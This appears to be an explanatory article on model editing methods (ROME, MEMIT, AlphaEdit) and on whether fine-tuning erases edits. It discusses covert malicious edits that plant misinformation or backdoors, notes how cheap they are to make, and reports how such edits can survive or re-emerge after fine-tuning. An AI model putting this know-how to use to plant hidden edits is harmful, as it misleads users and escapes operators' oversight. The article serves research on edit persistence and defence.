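# Fine-tuning after model editing: removing malicious edits, losing beneficial ones, and re-editing

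## Model edits and fine-tuning: what each changes in a model

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes one chosen fact or behaviour in a language model by altering its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Ideally, it leaves everything else unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, usually to suit it to a particular job. Many models are both edited and fine-tuned, often by people who don't know each other.

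Suppose a developer edits a model with publicly downloadable weights to name Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany in place of Olaf Scholz. Someone else then secretly edits the model to state that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19, and uploads it under an innocuous description. A company downloads this version and fine-tunes it on its own customer-service transcripts, which mention neither topic. The fine-tuning might remove either edit, both or neither.

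The garlic edit is a malicious edit, meaning one that somebody makes covertly to plant misinformation, bias, unsafe behaviour or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal). The chancellor update is a beneficial edit, one that the model's operator wants to keep, such as a correction, a privacy removal, or a safety or bias fix. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites the garlic claim from experiments on planting misinformation, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the chancellor to illustrate an ordinary update. The same software can make either edit, and its formulas have no term for intent.

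Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, treat the two questions as one problem because either outcome has a drawback. If fine-tuning erases edits, operators have to repeat their corrections in every newly fine-tuned model. If edits persist, fine-tuned models can inherit malicious edits from the model they started from. In their experiments, edits generally faded but many survived. The largest model they report on has about 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), and the direct evidence comes from factual edits on models of that size or smaller.

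### Where a model keeps a fact

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers; GPT-2 XL, an older model, has 48. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then processes each vector separately and adds the result to it.

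The MLP contains two matrices. The first expands the token's vector, typically to four times its original length, and a simple nonlinear function then suppresses many of the entries, giving a vector k. The second matrix, W, maps k back to the original length, so the MLP's output is Wk.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, act as memories. In their account, each row of a layer's first matrix is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and a matching vector in the second matrix is the value the layer retrieves. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key.

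Editing methods mostly use a coarser version of this idea, in which a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The key is the whole vector k that the MLP produces as it processes the subject, the value is the output Wk, and the matrix W stores the link between them.

The evidence for looking there comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), which introduced a test called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt and recorded its internal vectors, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject, which usually spoiled the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single recorded vector. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the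 last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Recall of a fact therefore depends heavily on the middle MLPs, although restoring the best single vector recovers less than half of the lost probability.

### Rewriting one fact

Locate-then-edit methods find the layers most involved in recalling a fact and rewrite their weights. The simplest is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which comes from the same study by Meng and colleagues and whose main step is a short algebraic calculation.

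Suppose W turns the subject's key k into the value Wk, which leads to the old answer, and an editor wants the value v∗ instead. The new matrix W′ = W + Δ has to satisfy W′k = v∗, so the change has to satisfy Δk = v∗ − Wk. Many matrices Δ do this. To find the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, take one row at a time. The row's dot product with k must equal the matching entry of the gap v∗ − Wk, and the shortest row with that property points along k itself. Stacking the rows gives

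W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying both sides by k confirms that W′k = v∗. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, which is what "rank-one" means.

A small example shows the effect. Let W have the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), let the key k be (1, 0, 0), and suppose the model gives the answer whose output coordinate is larger. Before the edit, the output is (1, 0), so the model gives the first answer. The editor wants the second and sets v∗ = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1) and kᵀk is 1, so the edit subtracts 1 from the top-left entry of W and adds 1 to the entry below it. The edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and k now gives (0, 1). The other two unit keys, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), still give (1, 0) and (0, 1).

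Those two keys kept their outputs because they are perpendicular to the edited key, but real keys overlap. The key (0.8, 0.6, 0) gave (1.4, 0) under the original matrix and gives (0.6, 0.8) under the edited one, so its answer has flipped too. This is sometimes useful, because the same subject in a differently worded sentence produces a slightly different key, and the edit should apply there too. If the overlapping key belongs to another subject, the change is an unwanted side effect.

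ROME limits the damage by changing what it minimises. Instead of the change with the smallest entries, it takes the change that least disturbs the values of existing keys. Meng and colleagues estimate how keys are distributed from a sample of Wikipedia text and summarise them in a covariance matrix C, which records the directions that ordinary text uses most. The edit becomes

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

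and reduces to the plain formula when C is the identity matrix. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, present ROME in the plain form, which is easier to follow but leaves out this protection.

ROME computes the formula's key by placing the subject after each of 50 short random passages and averaging the vectors that reach W at the subject's last token. It finds the value by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model produce the new object, with a penalty for altering how the model completes "[subject] is a". This search doesn't change the model's weights, which ROME edits only in the final step, with a single addition to one matrix.

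### Editing many facts, and other routes

ROME performs poorly when many edits are made one after another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used it to edit 10,000 facts in sequence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Edit success, the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer, was 21.0%, lower than the unedited model's 26.4% on the same questions. Their own method, MEMIT, reached 96.7%.

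MEMIT solves for all the facts at once. It stacks the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the gaps between wanted and current values as the columns of R, and computes

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again the covariance of existing keys, now multiplied by a weight that sets how much old associations count relative to new ones. ROME produces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT's update is a compromise between the new value and the old associations. In the small example, with the identity matrix as C₀, a single MEMIT update would move the output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A larger C₀ would keep it closer to the old output.

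MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds what the vector at layer 8 should be, then updates the layers in order, starting from layer 3. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required shift, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. This gives six edited layers (layers whose weights the edit changed) instead of one.

AlphaEdit starts from MEMIT and replaces the compromise with a restriction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, gather keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and look for its null space: the directions perpendicular to every key in it. A projection matrix P strips out of any proposed change whatever lies outside those directions. Since ΔP K₀ = 0, it follows that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and every preserved key keeps its value however large the edit is. The full update is

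Δ = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits don't trample old ones, and the identity matrix I keeps the solution stable.

The small matrix shows how projection protects other keys. If the fact to change in the original W has the key (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the target is again (0, 1), the plain rank-one formula produces the target but also changes the output for (0, 1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0.16, 0.6), which is wrong. Projecting the change so that it can't affect (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and leaving out the stabilising term, gives an edited matrix with the rows (−0.75, 1, 0) and (1.25, 0, 1). This matrix still produces the target, and both protected keys keep their values. The change to W is larger than with the plain formula, and all of it is in the first column.

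In practice the guarantee is approximate, because real key matrices rarely have exact null directions. Fang and colleagues instead keep the directions in which the old keys have very little presence (an eigenvalue of at most 0.01). After 2,000 sequential edits on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit's edit success was 98.9%, compared with about 66% for MEMIT. That comparison used CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements with a looser test, which counts an edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the AlphaEdit result and found that performance held up to 3,000 edits and degraded after around 5,000.

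MEND, introduced by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead trains small auxiliary networks to edit a model. It starts with the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would follow on a single corrected example, such as a question about the British prime minister paired with the new name. Following that gradient directly tends to overfit, so the auxiliary networks transform it into a better update. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so the networks need to process only those two vectors rather than the full matrix. Their training rewards the new answer on rephrased questions and penalises any change in the model's output on unrelated ones. This training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and each edit afterwards is quick.

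Memory-based methods keep the new fact outside the model's original weights. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes one of them, SERAC, which stores edits in a list and uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls under any of them. If it does, a separate model answers using the stored edit. Otherwise the original model answers. Another method, IKE, puts the new fact into the prompt. Fine-tuning the original model can't overwrite a list stored elsewhere, but a company that downloads only the weights doesn't receive the list. Whether an edit survives fine-tuning is mainly a question about methods that write into the weights, and those are the methods that Cheng and colleagues tested, as did Wen and Zhang.

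### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's existing weights, step by step, to make the training examples more probable. For large models, this takes a lot of compute and produces a second full set of weights.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual cheaper option. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W₀ and train an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

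B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and the small dimension they share is the rank r. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers for it. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the operator can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed.

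A rank-one edit is also a column times a row, so it has the same form as a LoRA addition of rank 1. An editor computes the numbers from one key and one wanted value, while LoRA training fits them to a whole dataset. The two methods can also change different matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLPs, which are the parts ROME and MEMIT edit. But LoRA can be applied to any weight matrix, so knowing that a company used LoRA is not enough to tell whether training altered the edited matrix.

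DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) refines LoRA. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning move the columns of a matrix, and separated each column's length from its direction. Under LoRA the two changed roughly in proportion. Full fine-tuning could change one a lot and the other only slightly. DoRA therefore trains them separately:

W = m (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

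The division rescales every column to length 1, and the vector m, which DoRA trains directly, sets the lengths. The edit in the first small example changes only direction, turning the first column from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while keeping its length at 1. The vector m adds few trainable weights. On a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, *CrossVLA* (2026) reports 34.08 million trainable weights for DoRA and 33.55 million for LoRA at the same rank, both under half a percent of the model.

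Youssef and colleagues compare what the various methods need in order to change a single fact:

| Method | Examples needed | Original weights changed | Weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | thousands | 100% | none |
| LoRA | hundreds | none before merging | about 1% |
| DoRA | hundreds | none before merging | about 1% |
| MEND | 1, after training its editor networks | up to 4% | none |
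| ROME | 1 | up to 1% | none |
| MEMIT | 1 | up to 3.4% | none |

In reported timings, MEND takes under 7 seconds to change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model once its editor networks are trained, and MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. Someone making malicious edits therefore needs very little data or computing power.

The zeros for LoRA and DoRA hold only while the adapter stays separate from the model. When the operator merges it, the product BA generally changes every entry of every matrix it applies to, even though training adjusted few numbers. A light fine-tuning run can therefore change far more of the model than an edit does, and it also changes the edited matrix if it covers the MLPs.

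The fine-tuning data may be unrelated to the edit. In an example from Wen and Zhang, an editor teaches a model that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and a second party then fine-tunes it on text that doesn't contain the claim's subject, relation or object. Such text provides no training signal for either removing or keeping the edit. The formulas for MEMIT and AlphaEdit include protection for existing knowledge, whereas the ordinary fine-tuning objective measures only how well the model predicts the new examples.

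## How much of an edit survives fine-tuning

Researchers measure what survives by testing the same edits before and after fine-tuning. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested up to 10,000 edits at a time in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the first version of *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*. Edit success usually fell, sometimes by less than a percentage point and in one case by 81 points. Wen and Zhang tested only 50 edits, but they also tracked facts the models had learned in their original training, and those facts survived fine-tuning better than most of the edits.

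### Scoring an edit

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. CounterFact, the set of false statements from the AlphaEdit comparison, has about 21,900 entries, such as one that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. zsRE holds questions with short answers, such as somebody's date of birth. The two differ in what counts as success. Write p for the prompt, o∗ for the answer the edit should produce and oᶜ for the original answer. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built, has the looser test:

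P(o∗ | p) > P(oᶜ | p)

On zsRE the new answer has to beat every other answer, not just the original:

o∗ = argmaxₓ P(x | p)

Suppose an edit changes the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model gives London a probability of 40%, Philadelphia 20% and Paris 10%. The edit passes CounterFact's test because Philadelphia is still more probable than Paris, but it fails zsRE's test because the most probable answer, and the one a user will see, is London.

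Edit success is the share of edits that pass on the prompt used to make the edit, and paraphrase success is the share that pass on a reworded prompt. Neighbourhood success measures whether the edit left other facts unchanged. For the Darrieux edit, *EngramEdit* (2026) gives "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" as the reworded prompt and "The native language of Montesquieu is" as the neighbouring one, where French should still be more likely than English. For zsRE, the neighbourhood test is whether the model correctly answers an unrelated trivia question, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*.

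A zsRE score is hard to interpret without the model's score before editing, which is already 23.5% for GPT-J, 32.8% for GPT-2 XL and 45.6% for Llama 2. One reason for these baseline scores, which *EngramEdit* states explicitly, is that the target of a zsRE edit is the correct answer rather than a false one, so the model may already give it. On CounterFact, the same three models score between 11% and 20% before editing.

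Partial credit also raises the scores. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes a newer editing method, marks zsRE answers token by token:

TokenAcc = (1/n) × (number of positions t at which yₜ is the model's top choice after p, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the correct answer, so a model that gets three of four tokens right scores 75%. Cheng and colleagues seem to score zsRE the same way, since 100 edits scored only as right or wrong couldn't produce a success rate of 86.03%.

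The formula also relies on teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer and checks its prediction at each position (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). A wrong first token therefore can't cause errors in the rest of the answer, as it can when the model writes the answer unaided. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures and found that every editing method scored lower without teacher forcing, with the largest drops among the methods that were already weak. Scores on even the stricter of the two datasets therefore somewhat overstate how well an edit works.

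These averages don't show what happens to individual edits. If 80 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning breaks 10 of them while 8 that had failed start working, edit success falls only from 80% to 78%. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of working edits that fail after fine-tuning, which in this example is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

### From 100 to 10,000 edits

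The finished study covers 254 configurations, up from 232 in the first version. Each combines a model, a dataset, an editing method, a number of edits and a kind of fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), Llama 2 (6.7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They inserted 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the edited models fully or with LoRA or DoRA. For training they used 170,000 questions from eight commonsense-reasoning benchmarks, seven multiple-choice and one yes-or-no. They didn't fine-tune the DeepSeek model, because editing had raised its zsRE score from 24.7% to only 31.7% at best.

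The first version gives separate results for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, in 108 combinations of editing and fine-tuning. Edit success fell in 93 of them, rose in 7 and stayed the same in 8. The falls varied enormously in size, as a selection of the zsRE results shows (all figures are percentages):

| Model and edits | Never edited | After editing | Then LoRA | Then DoRA | Then full fine-tuning |
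|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 by MEMIT | 23.47 | 99.07 | 88.79 | 89.87 | 97.95 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 by AlphaEdit | 23.47 | 89.81 | 49.97 | 23.64 | 74.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 by MEMIT | 32.80 | 80.00 | 58.37 | 58.39 | 81.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 by AlphaEdit | 32.80 | 97.18 | 67.80 | 76.72 | 18.04 |
| Llama 2, 100 by MEMIT | 45.61 | 86.03 | 76.30 | 72.00 | 22.67 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 by AlphaEdit | 45.61 | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

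GPT-J's edits survived fine-tuning best. With 100 MEMIT edits, it scored 100% on CounterFact both before fine-tuning and after LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning. Llama 2 kept most of its 100 MEMIT edits after LoRA and DoRA, but full fine-tuning lowered its score well below that of the never-edited model.

Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL left MEMIT's edits intact but removed AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit's final score of 18.04% is identical to that of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned without any edits, and the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores also match to two decimal places. Either the edits vanished completely or the figures come from the wrong row. Even if the figures are wrong, the larger runs suggest that fine-tuning removes most of AlphaEdit's effect, since its score fell from 93.1% to 24.7% with 1,000 edits and from 62.3% to 22.1% with 10,000.

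Edited models are best compared with unedited models that had the same fine-tuning. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA, Llama 2 scores about 50%, but with the same LoRA training and no edits it scores 46.9%. Editing had raised the score by 48 points, and fewer than 4 of them survived fine-tuning. With 100 MEMIT edits, 29 of 40 points survived by the same measure. With 1,000 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's score rose only from 45.6% to 51.4%, so the small drop to 46.5% under LoRA wiped out the whole gain relative to the unedited, fine-tuned model.

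Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged Llama 2 broadly, not just removed edits. On CounterFact, it left edit success between 47% and 49% in all six runs and neighbourhood success between 52% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. The edited models had passed between 69% and 86% of the neighbourhood tests before fine-tuning, so the damage extended to facts that nobody had edited. Full fine-tuning also worked poorly on the eight commonsense tasks, where Llama 2 averaged 54.6% even with no edits, compared with 79.9% after LoRA. The results for GPT-2 XL show the removal of edits more clearly. After AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning, its edit success on CounterFact was between 19% and 22%, about the same as before editing, and its neighbourhood success was 78% or higher.

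Full fine-tuning left most of GPT-J's edits almost intact, but it also taught the model much less than LoRA did. GPT-J scored 37.4% on the commonsense tasks after full fine-tuning, compared with 64.2% after LoRA. The edits may appear resilient partly because the training was weak.

Larger batches of edits generally decayed more. In GPT-J with MEMIT edits on zsRE, LoRA fine-tuning removed 10% of the edit success with 100 edits, 15% with 1,000 and 31% with 10,000. Testing with reworded prompts also showed larger losses. With 10,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact in the same model, LoRA lowered edit success from 99.1% to 94.3% and paraphrase success from 88.7% to 76.3%.

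### Comparing the methods

The summary figures in the first version contain several errors, so the individual results are a better basis for comparing methods. The LoRA and DoRA columns appear to be swapped in the summary of relative declines. The text also describes Llama 2's fall from 93.23% to 50.45% as the largest, but GPT-2 XL with 100 AlphaEdit edits lost 79 points on zsRE and 81 on CounterFact after full fine-tuning.

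The average relative fall in edit success, recomputed from the individual zsRE results, is 38% for full fine-tuning, 31% for LoRA and 29% for DoRA. Cheng and colleagues conclude that DoRA removes slightly more edits than LoRA, but their conclusion depends on the swapped columns. The corrected ordering is also unreliable. In two of the DoRA runs, both with 100 AlphaEdit edits, all three scores match the scores before fine-tuning to two decimal places, which looks more like a copying error than perfect survival. Without those two settings, the average fall is 31% for LoRA and 32% for DoRA, so there's no real sign of a difference between them.

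The gap between the editing methods is larger. AlphaEdit's edits lost 40% of their zsRE success on average and MEMIT's lost 24%. In GPT-2 XL with LoRA, however, MEMIT did slightly worse than AlphaEdit with 1,000 edits (losing 44% against 41%) and clearly worse with 10,000 (68% against 59%). The larger Llama 2 batches also lower MEMIT's average loss, because few of those edits worked before fine-tuning. Someone choosing an editing method for a model that will later be fine-tuned has some reason to prefer MEMIT, but should test it on that model.

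The flip ratios are harder to use. The highest that Cheng and colleagues report for GPT-J is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE followed by LoRA. But edit success in that run fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, a relative fall of 44%, so at least 44% of the working edits would have flipped if both figures used the same test for success. The formula in the paper's first version suggests how the tests differ. It defines a flip by CounterFact's comparison of the new answer with the original, and makes no exception for zsRE. If the new answer becomes less likely than some third answer but stays more likely than the original, edit success falls but no flip is counted.

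That can't be the whole explanation, because the CounterFact figures also disagree, even though they should share a single test. For 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J followed by LoRA, edit success is 100% before and after, so no edit can have flipped, but the listed flip ratio is 3%. It is safer to rely on the drops in edit success.

### Edited facts against original facts

Wen and Zhang added two controls that Cheng and colleagues did not use. They stopped each fine-tuning run at a fixed target, so that models edited in different ways received comparable amounts of training. They also tracked a set of facts the model had learned in its initial training, to see whether edits fade faster than ordinary knowledge.

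Both sets came from CounterFact. Wen and Zhang kept only facts the model was sure of, meaning that the correct answer led the runner-up by at least 10 percentage points of probability. From these they drew 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, with no subject, relation or object in common. They compared four editing methods:

- ROME, changing one fact at a time;
- MEMIT, changing ten facts at a time;
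- ordinary training of a single layer on the new fact;
- MALMEN, which, like MEND, trains a separate network to compute the weight change.

Editing continued until every edit worked. The edited copies of GPT-2 XL then went through four kinds of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Training examples | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Web text from Common Crawl | 60,000 | validation loss below 3.1 |
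| True CounterFact statements that the model had got wrong | 3,000 | accuracy above 70% |
| Film reviews labelled positive or negative | 25,000 | accuracy above 95% |
| Instructions paired with answers | 10,000 | validation loss below a set threshold |

Wen and Zhang removed every training text that contained a content word from the edited prompts or their true answers, and did the same for the original facts, so that the training data wouldn't contradict or reinforce what they were testing. They also used a stricter test than CounterFact's usual one, requiring the model to produce the right answer as its first meaningful word, after any filler such as "the".

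The edits generally faded more than the original facts, though the extent depended on the editing method and the training data. ROME and MEMIT retained the fewest edits after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but ROME retained the most of any method after training on the CounterFact-style statements. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as the original facts on three of the datasets, but less well on the CounterFact-style statements. No method made edits that were robust to all four kinds of training, so an edit that survives one fine-tuning run may not survive another.

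Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction-tuning experiment on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 examples. ROME's edits survived in 37.4% of cases, those from single-layer training in 63.4% and MALMEN's in 81.5%. The original facts scored between 81.7% and 83.1% in all three groups. With only 50 edited facts, ROME's figure has a standard error of about 7 points, which is far too small to account for the gap.

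The 100 original facts were selected so that the models knew all of them at the start. Editing alone cut that to about 80%, and it stayed near 80% after fine-tuning. Models that Wen and Zhang fine-tuned without editing first also ended up near 80%. It seems that fine-tuning can make a model forget roughly a fifth of these facts, and that the original facts looked stable in edited models because those models had already lost about that many. MALMEN's apparent parity between edits and original facts needs a similar qualification, since its edits fell 18 points from 100% during fine-tuning, while the original facts began near 80% and stayed there.

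Even with that allowance, ROME's edits lost far more than the original facts ever did. Just after editing, the models gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%, well above what they gave the original facts, so low confidence doesn't explain the loss. A high probability on an edited fact is therefore a poor predictor of whether the edit will last.

The neighbourhood scores in the larger study are consistent with this, at least for lighter fine-tuning. Fine-tuning MEMIT-edited GPT-J with LoRA or DoRA changed neighbourhood success on CounterFact by at most about 1 point, but lowered paraphrase success on the edited facts by 2.5 to 12.4 points.

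### Four outcomes for a single edit

An edit can work or fail before fine-tuning, and work or fail after it. Cheng and colleagues name the four combinations and give examples from their models:

| Outcome | Fact | Original answer | Wanted answer | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Religion of Edwin of Northumbria | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
| Erased | Where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
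| Emergent | Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |
| Impossible | Voice type of Gemma Bosini | singer | soprano | Au-natural | Au-natural |

Edit success can rise during fine-tuning on unrelated questions because some edits that had failed, called emergent edits, begin to work. After 1,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE, full fine-tuning raised GPT-2 XL's edit success from 77.9% to 81.2%, so the gains from emergent edits outweighed the losses. This helps an operator when the edits are beneficial, but a malicious edit that failed when its author tested it could also start working after someone unaware of it fine-tunes the model.

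The same edit can have different outcomes in different runs. In the study, changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English was a stable edit in one run and an emergent one in another, where the edited model answered "United States" and the fine-tuned model answered "English".

Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits are more likely to survive when their targets are common words. Their stable examples include "English", "Islam" and "piano", while an edit to "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, was lost. But they examined only a small number of cases by hand, and in one of these, an edit that moved the Indian television series *Savdhaan India* to Poland was also erased, even though "Poland" is not a rare word. The idea is plausible, but nobody has shown that word frequency predicts survival across a whole set of edits.

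### What replaces a lost edit

When fine-tuning erases an edit, the original answer sometimes returns. The answer for *Savdhaan India*, for example, went back to India. But the answer for Laurent Cars became London, which was neither the original answer nor the edited one. Cheng and colleagues observed that models often gave a common word of the same kind.

Wen and Zhang measured how much of a ROME edit survives later training on web text. They sorted each model's possible first words into the edited answer, the original answer, related terms (such as another country when the answer should be a country) and everything else, and averaged the probabilities over the 50 edits. The edited answer's probability fell quickly and the probability of related terms rose quickly before both levelled off. The original answer stayed improbable throughout. With the other editing methods they examined, too,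 a model that lost its edit usually produced a fluent sentence with a related but wrong answer.

Their Windows Mobile edit made "Apple" the new answer. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL ranked "Microsoft" first, with a probability of 25.8%. The edit raised "Apple" to 99.2% and reduced "Microsoft" to below 0.1%. Fine-tuning then weakened the edit, but "Microsoft" never returned to the top three. Less than halfway through the first pass over the fine-tuning data, "Apple" had dropped to 29.7% and "Intel" had risen to 17.9%. By 0.8 of a pass, "Intel" led, and after two full passes it had 24.7%, followed by "Nokia" and "Google".

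A test that looks only for the edited answer would correctly show that the Apple edit is gone but miss that the model is still wrong. The new error has no obvious source in the fine-tuning data. Wen and Zhang had removed every text containing "window", "mobile" or "develop", but the model's top answer was still "Intel".

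## Why fine-tuning disturbs edits, and which layers matter

Fine-tuning on text that never mentioned Windows Mobile still erased the Apple edit, so the training must have changed something the edit depended on. An edit depends on the matrix that stores it, the key that reaches the matrix, and the later layers that turn the matrix's output into a word. Fine-tuning can change any of these, and freezing the edited layers protects only the matrix.

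### Overwriting, key drift and rerouting

In the first small example, the edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) and turns the subject's key (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1), so the model gives the new answer.

Overwriting means that training changes W′ itself. Suppose LoRA adds the product of the column (0.6, −0.5) and the row (1, 0, 0) to W′. The first column of W′ changes from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.5), so the same key now gives (0.6, 0.5), and the old answer scores higher than the new one.

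Key drift needs no change to W′. The layers before the edited one produce the key, so training those layers changes it. If the key becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), the untouched matrix gives (0.8, 0.6), and again the old answer wins. For the plain rank-one edit, the output for any new key k′ is

W′k′ = Wk′ + (v∗ − Wk)(kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

The fraction (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk) is the share of the edit that still takes effect. Here it is 0.6, so the edit adds only 0.6 × (−1, 1) to the original matrix's output of (1.4, 0). ROME's full formula works the same way but weights the overlap by C⁻¹.

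The direction of the drift matters as much as its size. If the key had moved to (0.6, 0, 0.8), W′ would have given (0, 1.4), and the edit would have survived. Drift can also help an edit. A prompt whose key is (0.6, 0.8, 0) fails immediately after editing, but starts to work if training moves its key towards (1, 0, 0). This may be how some of the emergent edits arise.

Rerouting happens after the edited layer and leaves the edit itself intact. Suppose the edited matrix still turns the right key into (0, 1), but a later layer has learned to add (1.2, 0) whenever it receives that vector. The total is (1.2, 1), so the model gives the old answer.

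Swapping parts between the models from before and after fine-tuning could distinguish these causes, much as causal tracing restores one vector at a time. If putting back the old matrix restores the edit, fine-tuning had overwritten the edited weights. If giving the matrix its old key restores the edit, the key had drifted. If the matrix still produces the intended output but the answer is wrong, the cause is in later layers.

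MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several consecutive layers, so training the first of them overwrites part of the edit and also shifts the keys that reach the other edited layers. Applying LoRA only to attention leaves the edited MLP matrices unchanged, but it can still shift the keys because attention in earlier layers helps produce them.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model's activations

The most direct look inside edited and fine-tuned models comes from Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, another version of the large study of edit decay. They ran the same prompts through four copies of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2: the original, an edited copy, a fine-tuned copy, and one that they had edited and then fine-tuned. At each layer ℓ they recorded the model's activations, the vector h_ℓ(x) for a prompt x, and measured how far editing had moved it:

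‖h_ℓ(x) in the edited model − h_ℓ(x) in the original model‖

Cheng and colleagues did the same for fine-tuning. Editing shifted the activations only slightly, and only from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning shifted them more and across more layers. They conclude that edits are shallow, local disturbances that the broader effects of fine-tuning can overwrite.

Part of that contrast comes from the choice of prompts. Some were about the edited facts, while others came from the commonsense tasks and were unrelated to the edits. An edit is not supposed to affect unrelated prompts, so averaging over both groups makes its effect look smaller. It also makes the effect of fine-tuning look larger, because the models were training on the commonsense tasks. An average can't show whether the edits that disappeared were the ones whose activations had changed most.

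Cheng and colleagues also compared the directions of the shifts, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that two shifts point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposed. Fine-tuning moved the activations in directions nearly perpendicular to those of editing, and the researchers offer this as a reason why edits get overwritten. But they describe the results inconsistently, calling the shifts in the two fine-tuned copies the least similar pair in one paragraph and the most similar in the next. The second description is more plausible because both copies had the same training.

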